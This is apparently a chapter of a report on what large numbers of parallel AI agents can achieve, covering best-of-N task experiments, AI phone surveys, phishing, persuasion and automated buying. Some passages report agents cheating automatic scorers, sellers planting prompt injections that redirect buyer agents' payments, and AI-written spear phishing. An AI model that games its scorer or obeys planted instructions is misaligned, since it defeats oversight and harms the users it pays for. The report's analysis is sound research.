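Wang and colleagues ran the best recent test of how much extra attempts help on hard tasks. Their experiment used 12 long, automatically scored tasks, including speeding up programs for graphics chips, filling gaps in a formal mathematical proof, exploiting a flaw in a web browser and locating the source of groundwater pollution from well readings. An agent worked on a task for 12 hours, or six for the browser task, and its best valid submission counted. The main model, Qwen3.8-27B, has 27 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

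Wang and colleagues compared three ways of using 100 agents:

- 100 lone agents, of which the scorer keeps the best
- ten teams of ten, of which the scorer keeps the best team's result
- one team of 100

The members of a team shared an online forum where they could post what they had tried and what it scored. They had no manager or assigned roles.

Additional lone agents soon added less and less. Across the tasks, the first 20 agents delivered between 60% and 94% of the improvement that about 100 brought, and the first 50 delivered between 81% and 100%. We don't need to assume any special weakness in the agents to explain this, since a_N reaches 74% of its 100-attempt value at 20 attempts and 90% at 50.

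Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their average advantage across all 12 was 27%. The median advantage was about 13%. The proof task raised the average a lot, because the best team closed 54.8% of the gaps there and the best lone agent closed 19.0%. Wang and colleagues also tried one team of 100 on four tasks. It did 8% to 30% worse than ten teams of ten on all four, and on two it did worse than the best of 100 lone agents.

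The formula for the expected best explains most of this. Ten teams give ten draws instead of 100, which lowers a_N from 2.5 to 1.5. If teams and lone agents vary equally, a team's average must therefore be about one standard deviation higher. It was actually between 0.5 and 4.4 standard deviations higher, because teammates copy and improve each other's discoveries. In one run, six of eight teammates had resubmitted a colleague's new solution within ten minutes. In a large team, this copying probably makes everyone converge on one approach too early, and with a single team there is no second draw if that approach is poor. Putting one agent in charge made teams of ten even worse on the three tasks compared. "Engineering work done by many agents" discusses such coordination problems.

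The formula can overestimate the best score from a large number of lone agents. It was close on a network node classification task, where it predicts a best score of 81.7 from 100 agents and the measured value was 81.5. On one of the chip-programming tasks it predicts 15.5, but the best of 100 reached only 11.8, because the lone agents' programs clustered just below a speed they could not exceed. An average team reached 13.1. On 9 of the 12 tasks, the formula's prediction was higher than any lone agent's score. The table of gaps above is therefore probably too optimistic for large numbers of attempts, where the result depends on rare, exceptional ones.

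Wang and colleagues also compared the small Qwen model with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model that is older than GPT-6 Astra. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about $180, as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, Qwen teams scored higher than those agents on four of eight tasks. On the proof task, eight Qwen teams reached 52.0 and the five GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached 47.9. GPT-5.6 Sol had a high average score but varied little between runs, so repeating it added little. When Qwen was priced by the token instead of by the hour of chip time, its teams scored higher on six of the eight tasks.

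So a cheap model in large numbers can equal a much better one at the same cost, at least on some tasks. However, the GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked alone, and teams of them might have done better too. The advantage of teams also shrank when they used a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Those teams were clearly ahead on three of eight tasks, level on three and behind on two, though on one of those two both methods eventually reached the maximum score. Each task had only ten or eleven teams, so "the best of ten teams" is close to the single best run observed.

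On the one task where Wang and colleagues compared the two, running extra copies of an agent raised scores more than giving one agent extra time. Agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The better of two six-hour agents averaged 57.6, for the same number of agent-hours as one twelve-hour run. This advantage applies to attempts that can run in parallel, not to the serial steps covered in "Whether throughput and engineering skill together make a step change".

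### When nothing keeps score

The experiment cannot show what teams achieve without a scorer. The scorer was used to pick the winner at the end, and on most tasks agents also used its scores during the work to see which of their ideas had helped. The forum was useful largely because agents could post measured scores there. On two tasks, agents got no official score until the deadline, although they could run their own tests. Teams did 9% better than lone agents on one of these tasks and 2% worse on the other, which is too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

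Even these scorers could be cheated. Wang and colleagues excluded runs on two chip-programming tasks because the agents had found a known way to cheat the scorer. An earlier version of one of these tasks had let programs cheat by reusing stored outputs. Keeping the highest of 100 scores would favour runs that cheat.

Plenty of useful work has no automatic scorer but leaves evidence that a model can examine. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran eight copies of a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, on web research questions. On BrowseComp, a test that requires finding obscure facts online, a single copy answered 27% of questions correctly, and at least one of the eight was right on 59%. A majority vote raised the result only to 33%. Choosing the answer whose copy reported the most confidence gave 51%. An additional agent that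 could search all eight copies' work for particular claims and read the relevant passages reached 56%, and added about 6% to the cost of the eight runs.

On BrowseComp, the checking agent achieved about 90% of the gain a perfect verifier would have achieved. On a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it achieved about half. One copy answered 25% of those questions correctly, at least one of eight copies was right on 51%, and the checking agent was right on 37%. The results probably differ because an obscure fact is hard to find but easy to confirm once someone has found the right page, whereas checking an expert's answer can take as much knowledge as giving it.

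Long reports are hard to vote on because no two are the same. On one set of research tasks, the average report scored 37.5, and choosing the most confident of eight raised the score only to 37.7. The checking agent scored 45.3 by writing a new report from the material that all eight copies had gathered. The copies had the same task but found different things, so their work partly added up.

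## Phone calls and messages

Phone calls suit many copies of an agent working in parallel because most calls on a list are short and independent of one another. But somebody has to answer each call, and adding copies of the agent does not increase the number of people available to answer.

### How an automated call works

A calling agent is a chain of programs:

1. A telephone service dials the number and relays the sound of the call.
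2. Speech recognition turns the other person's words into text, and another program judges when that person has finished talking.
3. A language model reads the conversation so far and writes a reply.
4. A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the call ends.
5. A language model goes through the transcript and extracts the answer, such as a price or the time of an appointment.

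In some newer systems, a single model that takes in speech and produces speech replaces steps 2 to 4.

The hardest part of a call for an agent is knowing when to talk. People usually answer each other within about a fifth of a second, but they also pause that long in the middle of a sentence, so an agent that replies at once interrupts them, while waiting to be sure they have finished makes it sound hesitant. If the person talks over the agent, it has to stop and work out how much of its reply they heard. The speed at which the model generates text matters less, since even the fully loaded chip in the earlier example generated it faster than people talk. A call-centre worker at a credit-card company finds AI callers fairly easy to spot by their flat voices and a slight delay before they answer, according to Newmoney.gr's summary of a Business Insider article.

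Recordings and menus cause other failures. An agent can mistake a voicemail greeting for a person and start asking its question, and a menu may require key presses. In Twilio's *From Idea to Index*, Matt Cortland, the engineer behind a survey of Irish pub prices, calls menus one of the biggest obstacles he met, and he had to build separate routes through them. One of his calls reached a hotel chain's automated phone system, and the two programs kept talking without answering each other until the call ended without a price. Waiting on hold takes no skill, but it keeps a line busy and adds to the call charges.

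Jokes can cause errors when a model extracts information from call transcripts. *A man used AI to call 3,000 Irish bartenders* (Angelo, 2026, Fortune) quotes a bartender in Enniskillen who said a pint cost twenty-five pounds and then offered it for five. Probably neither was the real price, and the model reading the transcript has to detect that.

### Three thousand pubs in a weekend

Ireland's Central Statistics Office stopped tracking the price of a pint in 2011. Over the St Patrick's weekend of March 2026, Cortland had Rachel, an agent with a Northern Irish accent, ring pubs across the island and ask the price of a Guinness. He took the phone numbers from Google's map service and used Anthropic's Claude to extract the prices. Tech.eu's *Meet Rachel* (2026) quotes him as saying it cost about €200 "plus a lot of my time".

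| Stage | Pubs | Share of pubs called | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called | over 3,000 | 100% | €0.07 |
| Answered | 2,052 | about 68% | €0.10 |
| Gave a price | over 1,000 | about 33% | €0.20 |

Published counts of the pubs called differ. SlashGear's *Engineer Launches Genius AI Scheme* gives over 6,000, but Angelo and the Laois Nationalist's *AI chatbot discovers Laois is cheapest on average for pint of Guinness* both give about 3,000, as does the Guinndex's *Press Kit* (2026) on Cortland's own site. The larger number is probably the size of his list, which the press kit puts at more than 6,500 pubs. Many of those had no phone number. The press kit also gives over 2,000 verified prices in one place and over 1,000 in another, perhaps because members of the public have since added their own. All these numbers, including the €200, originally came from Cortland.

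One person would have needed about 41 hours, or one working week, to make the 3,000 pub calls if each lasted 49 seconds. That is the average for outgoing calls by AI agents in the Russian vendor data discussed below; nobody measured the average for the pub calls. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier, the person would have cost about $1,225, or $1.20 per price if as many pubs cooperated, compared with the agent's €0.20 (about 23 cents). A person who could joke back might have got prices from some of the thousand or so pubs that answered without giving one, but even with a price from every pub that answered, the person would have cost about 60 cents per price.

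The saving of roughly $1,000 would pay for 33 hours of work at the same wage. Cortland may well have spent more than 33 hours testing dozens of voices and rewriting the script several times. The first survey may therefore have saved no labour, but a repeat would save nearly the whole week.

The survey also needed very little parallel work. Two copies could have made the 41 hours of calls in two twelve-hour days. Calling every pub at once on separate lines would have taken a few minutes, but a weekend was soon enough. The survey was possible because each call was cheap and the caller would ask the same question 3,000 times.

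Early versions of Cortland's agent repeated the price back to check it, but this lengthened the calls and gave staff time to grow suspicious, so he removed the check. A "verified" price in the index is what one employee said, without confirmation. The lowest is €3.00 a pint, and according to the press kit, the publican who gave it may have been joking.

The effect on prices was small. According to Fortune's headline, pubs are lowering their prices to compete, but the article reports one pub that cut its price by 40 cents, and the source for that is Cortland.

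### Reaching a person

The yield of a calling campaign is the product of three quantities:

successes = N × r × s

Running many copies of an AI agent increases the number of calls, while better reasoning mostly increases the share of conversations that succeed. The share of calls that reach a person depends largely on who is being called and why.

The Russian vendor Savvi analysed 57,700 calls that its AI agents handled for 101 companies between June and November 2026. CNews' *Более половины звонков голосовых ИИ-агентов приходится на обзвон клиентов* (2026) reports that 65% of outgoing calls led to a conversation, 21% reached voicemail, 8% got no answer or a busy line, and 6% never connected. Job candidates were the hardest to reach, with 34% of calls to them going to voicemail. Savvi's founder says that companies should judge such calls by results, such as how many customers confirmed an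 appointment, but the published figures don't include those results.

Calls in general reach a live person much less often. *The State of AMD 2026* (2026), by AMDY, a company that sells software for detecting answering machines, covers 2.3 billion answered calls made by people and programs of all kinds. One in eight reached a live person. The comparable share for Savvi, excluding calls that neither a person nor a machine answered, is about three in four. Both companies have something to sell, but the gap is too large to be only marketing. Savvi's customers were mostly calling people who already had dealings with them, and pubs publish their numbers because they want calls.

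If only one in eight answered calls in the pub survey had reached a person, and half of those people had given a price, collecting a thousand prices would have taken 16,000 answered calls. At seven cents each, an agent could make those calls for about €1,100, so a caller can still make up for a low r with a larger N. But other people would then get more unwanted calls, which would give them another reason not to answer.

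### Assistants that ring on a user's behalf

In the autumn of 2026, three large companies began to offer consumers calling agents. Elon Musk announced calling for his Grok Bot on 25 October, and general release followed on 3 November. Teslarati's *Elon Musk's Grok Bot is picking up the phone now* (2026) describes a call to the cable company Comcast in which the bot got through the phone menu, turned down three upsells and cited a competitor's cheaper offer. After about 25 minutes, it had negotiated an offer to cut the user's monthly bill from $84 to $45, and it asked him before accepting. Another user recovered a $100 gift card in a 51-minute call. These are successes that users chose to post. In another case, a representative refused to cancel a subscription after learning that the caller was an AI.

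Meta's Muse followed on 12 November. It can call only businesses in the United States. Subscriptions start at $20 a month, according to Keverenge (2026), *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*. Many businesses hang up on it, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*.

Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* that Google released a preview of Gemini's "Call for Me" in September to paying American subscribers with its newest phone. In November, Google added the previous year's phones. Centrum.cz's *Google posílá na Pixely obří balík novinek* lists the remaining conditions, including an American SIM card and an American number at the other end. Users approve in advance which personal details Gemini may give out, but it will not share card numbers, passwords or health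 information, so it can't handle most calls that end in a payment.

None of these products lets one person make a thousand calls at once. Grok Bot's terms prohibit mass calling and marketing, and EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* (2026) reports that users must approve each call separately. Gemini dials through the user's mobile connection. The advantage for an individual is therefore that the program can stay on long calls. Many people would let a program spend 51 minutes on the phone for a $100 gift card, though few would do it themselves.

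Few customers call to say they will leave, so companies can give a discount to those who do. If AI agents make that call for every customer, the discount becomes an ordinary price cut, and companies will probably withdraw it. The first users of such agents may therefore save more than later users.

### Phishing and persuasion

Researchers have measured success per contact most carefully for phishing (tricking people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password) and for persuasion. In 2023, IBM's X-Force security team compared a phishing email written by its own specialists with one written by ChatGPT. Employees of the company that agreed to the test clicked on the human email 14% of the time and on the AI email 11% of the time. The specialists spent about 16 hours on their email, while the AI version took five minutes. The time saved matters much more when each recipient gets a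 different email, because an email sent to everyone has to be written only once.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested personalized phishing emails. Their system searched the web for information about each person and used it to write the email. 54% of recipients clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails. The study had only 101 participants in four groups, so the true rates for AI and experts could easily differ by twenty points. It also measured clicks rather than money lost, and the models it tested are now old.

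By these figures, a fraudster who sends generic emails to 4,500 people gets as many clicks as one who sends tailored emails to 1,000. Before language models, tailoring took hours of work per victim, so most fraudsters had to choose between a large number of targets (N) and a high success rate (s). An automated system lets them send tailored emails to many people.

AI now appears to be more persuasive per conversation than skilled people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), an experiment with almost 77,000 British participants, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less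 accurate.

If the threefold advantage in skill over canvassers carried over to the telephone, a thousand copies would raise as much per hour as 3,000 canvassers. But people in an experiment have agreed to take part, unlike someone who picks up the phone at dinner. If people were only a third as likely to stay on the line with an AI as with a canvasser, the advantage in skill would disappear.

The number of households to call is also limited. At five minutes a call, a thousand copies of an agent can call a million households in about 83 hours. After that, they can only call the same households again.

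### When the lines fill up

Calls also use the time of the person who answers. Staff at the 2,052 pubs that picked up spent a total of about 28 hours on Cortland's survey, at 49 seconds per call, and he paid nothing for their time.

A thousand copies can ring a thousand pubs at once, but they can't usefully ring one company at once. Suppose a call centre has 20 staff and calls last five minutes on average, so it can handle at most 240 calls an hour. The Erlang C formula, a standard tool for deciding how many staff a call centre needs, gives the average wait as

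wait = C × T / (m − a)

T is the average length of a call, m is the number of staff, a is the average number of staff busy with calls, and C is the chance that a caller has to wait. The formula assumes that calls arrive at random and no caller gives up. With 200 calls an hour, a is 16.7, C is 34% and the average wait is 30 seconds. With 230 calls an hour, an increase of 15%, a is 19.2, C is 79% and the average wait is nearly five minutes, about nine times as long.

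When more than 240 calls arrive in an hour, the queue grows until some callers hang up. This limits the queue when the callers are people, but an AI agent can stay on hold all day. If half of the callers are agents that do so, most of those who hang up will be human.

Large-scale calling by AI agents is still mainly a forecast. Newmoney.gr reports that AI agents are a small but quickly growing share of callers. One insurance-claims worker in California gets several calls per shift from the same law firm's AI agent. When she can't answer a question, it insists on staying on the line until it reaches a colleague. In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, Loosemore (2026) warns that assistants like Muse could vastly increase demand on phone lines, although he thinks British services probably have a few years to prepare. He adds that a disabled person might reasonably ask a service to accept calls from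 an agent, which would make refusing all such calls legally risky.

### Rules on automated calls

American law treats calls to individuals much more strictly than calls to businesses. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most artificial-voice calls to mobile phones unless the recipient has consented, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The recipient can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law deliberately, so three thousand unlawful calls could lead to claims of at least $1.5 million. The ban mostly excludes business landlines, which may be one reason the consumer assistants began by calling businesses.

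In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement was set to take effect in August 2026, after the pub survey. Rachel did not volunteer that it was an AI, and most staff never noticed, though Tech.eu says it would admit this if asked. The Guinndex's present agent says it is an AI at the start of every call. If this disclosure reduced the share of calls that yield a price from a third to a tenth, each price would still cost about 67 cents.

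Grok Bot's terms require it to identify itself as a virtual assistant, and Gemini announces that it is an AI and that it is recording the call. The user remains responsible, and *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) describes the user as the caller of record. A person who approves one call at a time can take that responsibility seriously, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so for a thousand simultaneous calls.

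### How receivers respond

The evidence on whether people trust AI callers is mixed. Regal, a company that sells voice agents, told Fortune that people spend 14% more time talking to its AI than to human representatives and give longer answers. Longer calls could mean that people are comfortable, or that the agent is slow. Some businesses hang up on Muse, which suggests less goodwill, at least towards agents that call uninvited.

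Large companies are starting to set conditions for calls from AI agents. TTEC, which runs call centres for other firms, noticed odd-sounding callers about eighteen months ago and asked its clients what to do about them. Its software now flags AI callers partly by checking whether they ring from the customer's registered number. The agents also often fail security questions because they lack the answers. Routine AI calls from doctors' offices to insurers usually go smoothly. For other calls, some firms have tightened identity checks, which also inconveniences human customers, and some block AI callers altogether. The heads of Alorica, another call-centre company, suggest a register of approved agents.

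Receivers can also use agents to answer calls. On Google's newest phones in the United States, Gemini can ask an unknown caller what the call is about and keep talking until the owner decides whether to pick up, according to Business Standard's *Google's November Pixel Drop* (2026). This removes the limit of one call at a time, because the receiver can run as many copies as the caller. It also removes much of the caller's advantage, since a thousand calls to a thousand screening agents use computing power on both sides, and a person still hears only the few that get through. If both sides want to exchange information, their agents have little reason to turn text into speech and back, and an online price list would work better. The Guinndex's press page, for example, asks AI agents to email instead of calling.

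## Orders and payments

A buyer who can place many orders at once may gain by finding a lower price, reaching a bargain before anyone else, or buying up more of a scarce item than other people can. Simple programs did all of this long before language models existed, so we can look at how much fast mass ordering has been worth.

### Finding a better price

A buyer who collects several quotes pays only the lowest. The economist George Stigler (1961) worked out what each extra quote is worth in *The Economics of Information*. If F(p) is the share of sellers who charge p or less, the chance that n quotes are all above p is [1 − F(p)]^n. For prices spread evenly between 0 and 1, this makes the expected lowest quote 1/(n + 1). For prices spread evenly from $80 to $120, it becomes

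expected lowest price = 80 + 40/(n + 1)

| Quotes | Expected lowest price |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 |
| 2 | $93.33 |
| 10 | $83.64 |
| 100 | $80.40 |
| 1,000 | $80.04 |

The first ten quotes capture 82% of the possible saving, and the next 990 save another $3.60. Stigler noted that each additional quote saves less on average than the one before, whatever the distribution of prices. Returns diminish in much the same way in best-of-N sampling.

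As the blog Healthcare Economist summarises it, his rule is to keep searching until the expected saving from one more quote, multiplied by the quantity bought, is less than the cost of getting it. In this example the best number of quotes is about √(40q/c) − 1, where q is the number of units and c is the cost of a quote. In the earlier example of price quotes, c was $2.63 for a person and $0.56 for an agent at the average token price.

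| Units bought | Person's best number of quotes | Agent's best number | What the agent saves, net of search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | $9 (9%) |
| 100 | 38 | 84 | $108 (1.3%) |
| 10,000 | 389 | 844 | $1,100 (0.1%) |

Cheap quotes therefore help small buyers the most, relative to what they spend. Someone about to spend $800,000 can already afford to pay a person to get 389 quotes. An agent would mainly save that buyer time, since the person would need about 34 hours.

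Longer lists of quotes also contain more errors. Suppose the agent wrongly records 1% of prices at half their true value. A list of ten quotes would have about a 10% chance of containing an error, but a list of a thousand would contain about ten, and they would all be at the top when the buyer sorted the list by price. The cheapest pint in the Irish pub survey may be an example, as the publican may have been joking. Calling the twenty cheapest sellers again would catch most of these errors with little extra work.

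A harder problem is that quotes can be expensive to prepare. The economist Chun-Hui Miao modelled a market in which sellers must spend money to learn what a job would cost them. He found that a buyer may do best to ask only two sellers, even if asking is free. Sellers have to recover the cost of their losing quotes, and a builder who knows that 999 others are bidding has little reason to visit the site. A thousand quotes are mainly useful for goods with a price list. When the list is online, an ordinary program can collect the prices without an AI model.

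### Getting there first

High-frequency trading is the oldest large-scale case of software that is superhuman at placing orders but lacks human-level reasoning. When news moves a share's price, offers that traders posted a moment earlier are out of date. Fast firms race to trade at the old prices, while the firms that posted the offers race to cancel them. Economists call the profit from these races latency arbitrage.

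Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured the races using messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary trading records leave out, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won.

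For shares in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per share per minute. Most often, a race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The busy chip in the earlier example takes about 38 thousandths of a second to write one token for each conversation, which is long enough for thousands of such races. Because only the fastest order wins, a single program with a few fixed rules would beat a thousand copies of a language model in every race.

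An average race was worth only about half a price tick, the smallest step by which a price can change. But races made up about 20% of trading volume, and the researchers estimated that they act as a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. That comes to around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

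The estimate covers only one source of these firms' income and rests on old data. Still, it is some evidence against the premise that much real-world power comes from activities such as buying and selling. Trading firms have been thousands of times faster than people for many years, yet they take only a small amount from other people's trades through these races. Competition among equally fast machines probably explains much of this, and it would also limit the gains of AI agents once many buyers had them.

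Speed also multiplies mistakes. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital was handling orders for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. According to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, some of these orders triggered a known defect in Knight's order router. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that, by the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) count, the router turned 212 customer orders into four million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight traded more than 397 million shares.

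Knight lost $460 million, about $10 million a minute. It had a tool that monitored its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that nobody had linked the tool to order entry, so nothing stopped automatically when the company exceeded its limits. Staff looked for the fault while the orders continued. It was on one of eight servers, and their first attempted repair spread it to the other seven. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty under the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that brokers need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

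Although a language model might have noticed that something was wrong with the four-millionth order, each copy of an agent sees only its own order, which may look sensible. A person or program that can see all the orders together therefore has to check them.

### Buying more than others can

Concert tickets are limited and often sell for less than fans would pay, so whoever buys the most can resell them at a profit. New York's attorney general reported in 2016 that one bot (a simple automated program) had bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert within a minute, although the seller allowed four per customer. Unlike finding a lower price by searching, buying tickets this way leaves fewer for other people.

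The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (BOTS Act) made it illegal in the United States to bypass the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or queues. It also bans anyone who took part in this, or should have known about it, from reselling the tickets. Brokers who used bots had mostly been breaking the seller's terms, but under the act they face fines. The act applies only to events at venues that hold more than 200 people, and it does not ban automated buying itself. It does not target an agent that buys one ticket for its user without bypassing any controls.

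The government has seldom used the law. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases in January 2021, against three New York brokers. Their penalties totalled $31 million, but they had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. In August 2025 the commission sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that the firm had bought about 380,000 tickets in fourteen months. The law does not cover bots that buy up games consoles or trainers, though members of Congress have repeatedly proposed extending it to shops.

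The Maryland case also shows that speed is a small part of this business, and a comparatively easy one to program. According to the complaint, the firm used thousands of ticket accounts, many card numbers and disguised internet addresses, and paid nearly $57 million for the tickets.

### Agents that buy and sell

AI agents can do more than those programs, since they can read a description, ask a question and bargain. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market to see how well they do it. In the larger version, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents, which sold Mexican food or building work. A customer agent had to find a business with the right items and amenities, ask about details, receive proposals and pay for one. Its score was

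utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value was twice the average price of the items, so a cheap meal without the requested parking counted as a loss of the whole price.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search, and worse still when the list of results was longer. With a hundred results instead of three, total customer welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, while Gemini contacted all of them and did no better.

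Agents accepted the first proposal to arrive 60–100% of the time and almost never the third, so Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. In Stigler's model, an agent that accepts the first offer pays $100 on average, even if it has a thousand sellers to choose from. The businesses in this test may have been identical, as they were in a related test of listing order, in which case accepting the first offer would have cost the customer nothing. But an agent that stops early has no way to check whether a later offer is better. A simple remedy is to have ordinary software collect offers until a deadline and sort them before passing any to the model.

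These models are about a year old or more, and newer results are mixed. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats a model's choices as evidence of its preferences only if the model is not too sensitive to the order of the options. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers still strongly preferred early options. In an experiment with 48 songs, however, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that position had little effect on most models' choices and more on people's. The bias seems to depend on the task and the model.

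A small bias matters more when a buyer uses many copies of an agent that all share it. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), an earlier test called ACES found that shopping agents chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. A thousand copies with the same bias may buy all of one seller's stock, where shoppers with different habits would spread their orders across sellers. Sellers can exploit shared biases, because a marketing cue that works on one copy, such as a badge or a claim of popularity, will probably work on the rest. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures a cue by how much more a seller can charge with it and still be chosen, and it found that models partly share the same weaknesses.

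Some sellers will go further and plant instructions for the agent in their product descriptions, which is known as prompt injection. In *Magentic Marketplace*, these instructions often redirected all payments to the cheating business when the customer agents ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. This weakens the case for running many buyer agents on small, cheap models, because a seller can reuse the same instructions on every copy that visits.

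Real shops have been a harder test than simulated ones. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Later that year, Anthropic stopped most of the losses by using newer models and requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

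In Anthropic's next trial, *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded with each other. 69 employees each told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled for a week without human approval and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The average deal was worth about $22, and few people would have spent half an hour bargaining over that. Like the 51-minute phone call for a gift card, the haggling became worthwhile because a program did it.

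Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. People with Haiku did not notice the difference and rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

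Reasoning quality affects prices, but a weak negotiator can sometimes compensate by getting more quotes. Opus's advantage as a buyer was about 12% of the average price. In Stigler's example, going from one quote to four lowers the expected price by the same 12%. Getting more quotes works for a standard pump that many firms sell, but not for a particular second-hand bicycle, which only its owner can sell. It also would not have helped the employee whose agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

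### What an order needs besides speed

In *Project Deal*, Anthropic gave each participating employee $100. The employees knew the people they were trading with and handed over the goods in person, so money, trust and delivery were settled before the agents began. A company that wants to place a thousand real orders has to arrange all three itself.

A buyer who uses many agents to place orders usually runs out of money before running out of agents. A thousand agents cost about $4,000 an hour at the average token price. If each places one $500 order in that hour, the buyer needs $500,000 for the orders, more than a hundred times the cost of running the agents. Running more agents does not give the buyer more money to spend, although agents that find better deals may let the buyer purchase more with it.

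Credit lets an agent order more than it can pay for at once, but suppliers give credit to customers they know. A firm with a ten-year record of paying its bills may get thirty days to pay, while a new customer normally pays in advance. An agent can fill in a thousand credit applications in a few minutes, but that doesn't give it a payment record.

Shops and banks also tie accounts to people. To open an account, a buyer may need a working phone number, a card, an address or an identity document, and banks must check who their customers are. A person can lend an agent an existing account, but a thousand orders from one account within a minute look like fraud and are likely to trigger a block. The ticket brokers allegedly used thousands of accounts to avoid such blocks.

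Stock also limits how much agents can buy. Ten suppliers with fifty pumps each can sell 500 pumps, however many agents ask for them. If the agents work for different buyers, they may just bid up the price. Once an order goes through, warehouse handling and delivery still take as long as usual, which matters most when later work has to wait for the delivery, as "Whether throughput and engineering skill together make a step change" discusses.

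### Permission to pay

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know that the cardholder wanted it. Several companies have designed protocols, or shared sets of technical rules, to prove this. Google developed its Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. As Bansal and colleagues describe it, the protocol relies on "Mandates", which are permissions with a cryptographic signature that others can check. For a purchase made while the user is away, it works roughly like this:

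1. The user signs a mandate that states what the agent may buy and within what limits, such as running shoes for under $100.
2. The agent finds a product, and the shop signs an offer with the exact items and price.
3. The agent accepts the offer if it falls within the user's mandate.
4. The payment company receives a record that an agent took part and can check the signatures before it releases the money.

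If the user is present, they approve the final basket. In a different design, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, the agent gives the shop a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount. Neither design requires the agent to have the full card number.

These signatures establish who authorised a payment, which helps when a customer disputes it. An agent can still buy the wrong product with a valid mandate, for example because it believed a fake award.

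Running many copies of an agent adds a further risk, because a limit of $50 per order lets a thousand copies spend $50,000 if each places one order. The buyer therefore also needs a limit on the total, and a program that counts every order against it before payment is sent. Knight Capital had such limits but had not connected them to a system that would have stopped the orders.

### Whether shops must let agents in

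A shop may refuse to deal with agents even when they can pay. The main American dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it would not allow the assistant in its store, and sued in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

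On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that order. The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that the user accesses the store, with the assistant as a tool, because only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. In September the court refused to change its decision, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

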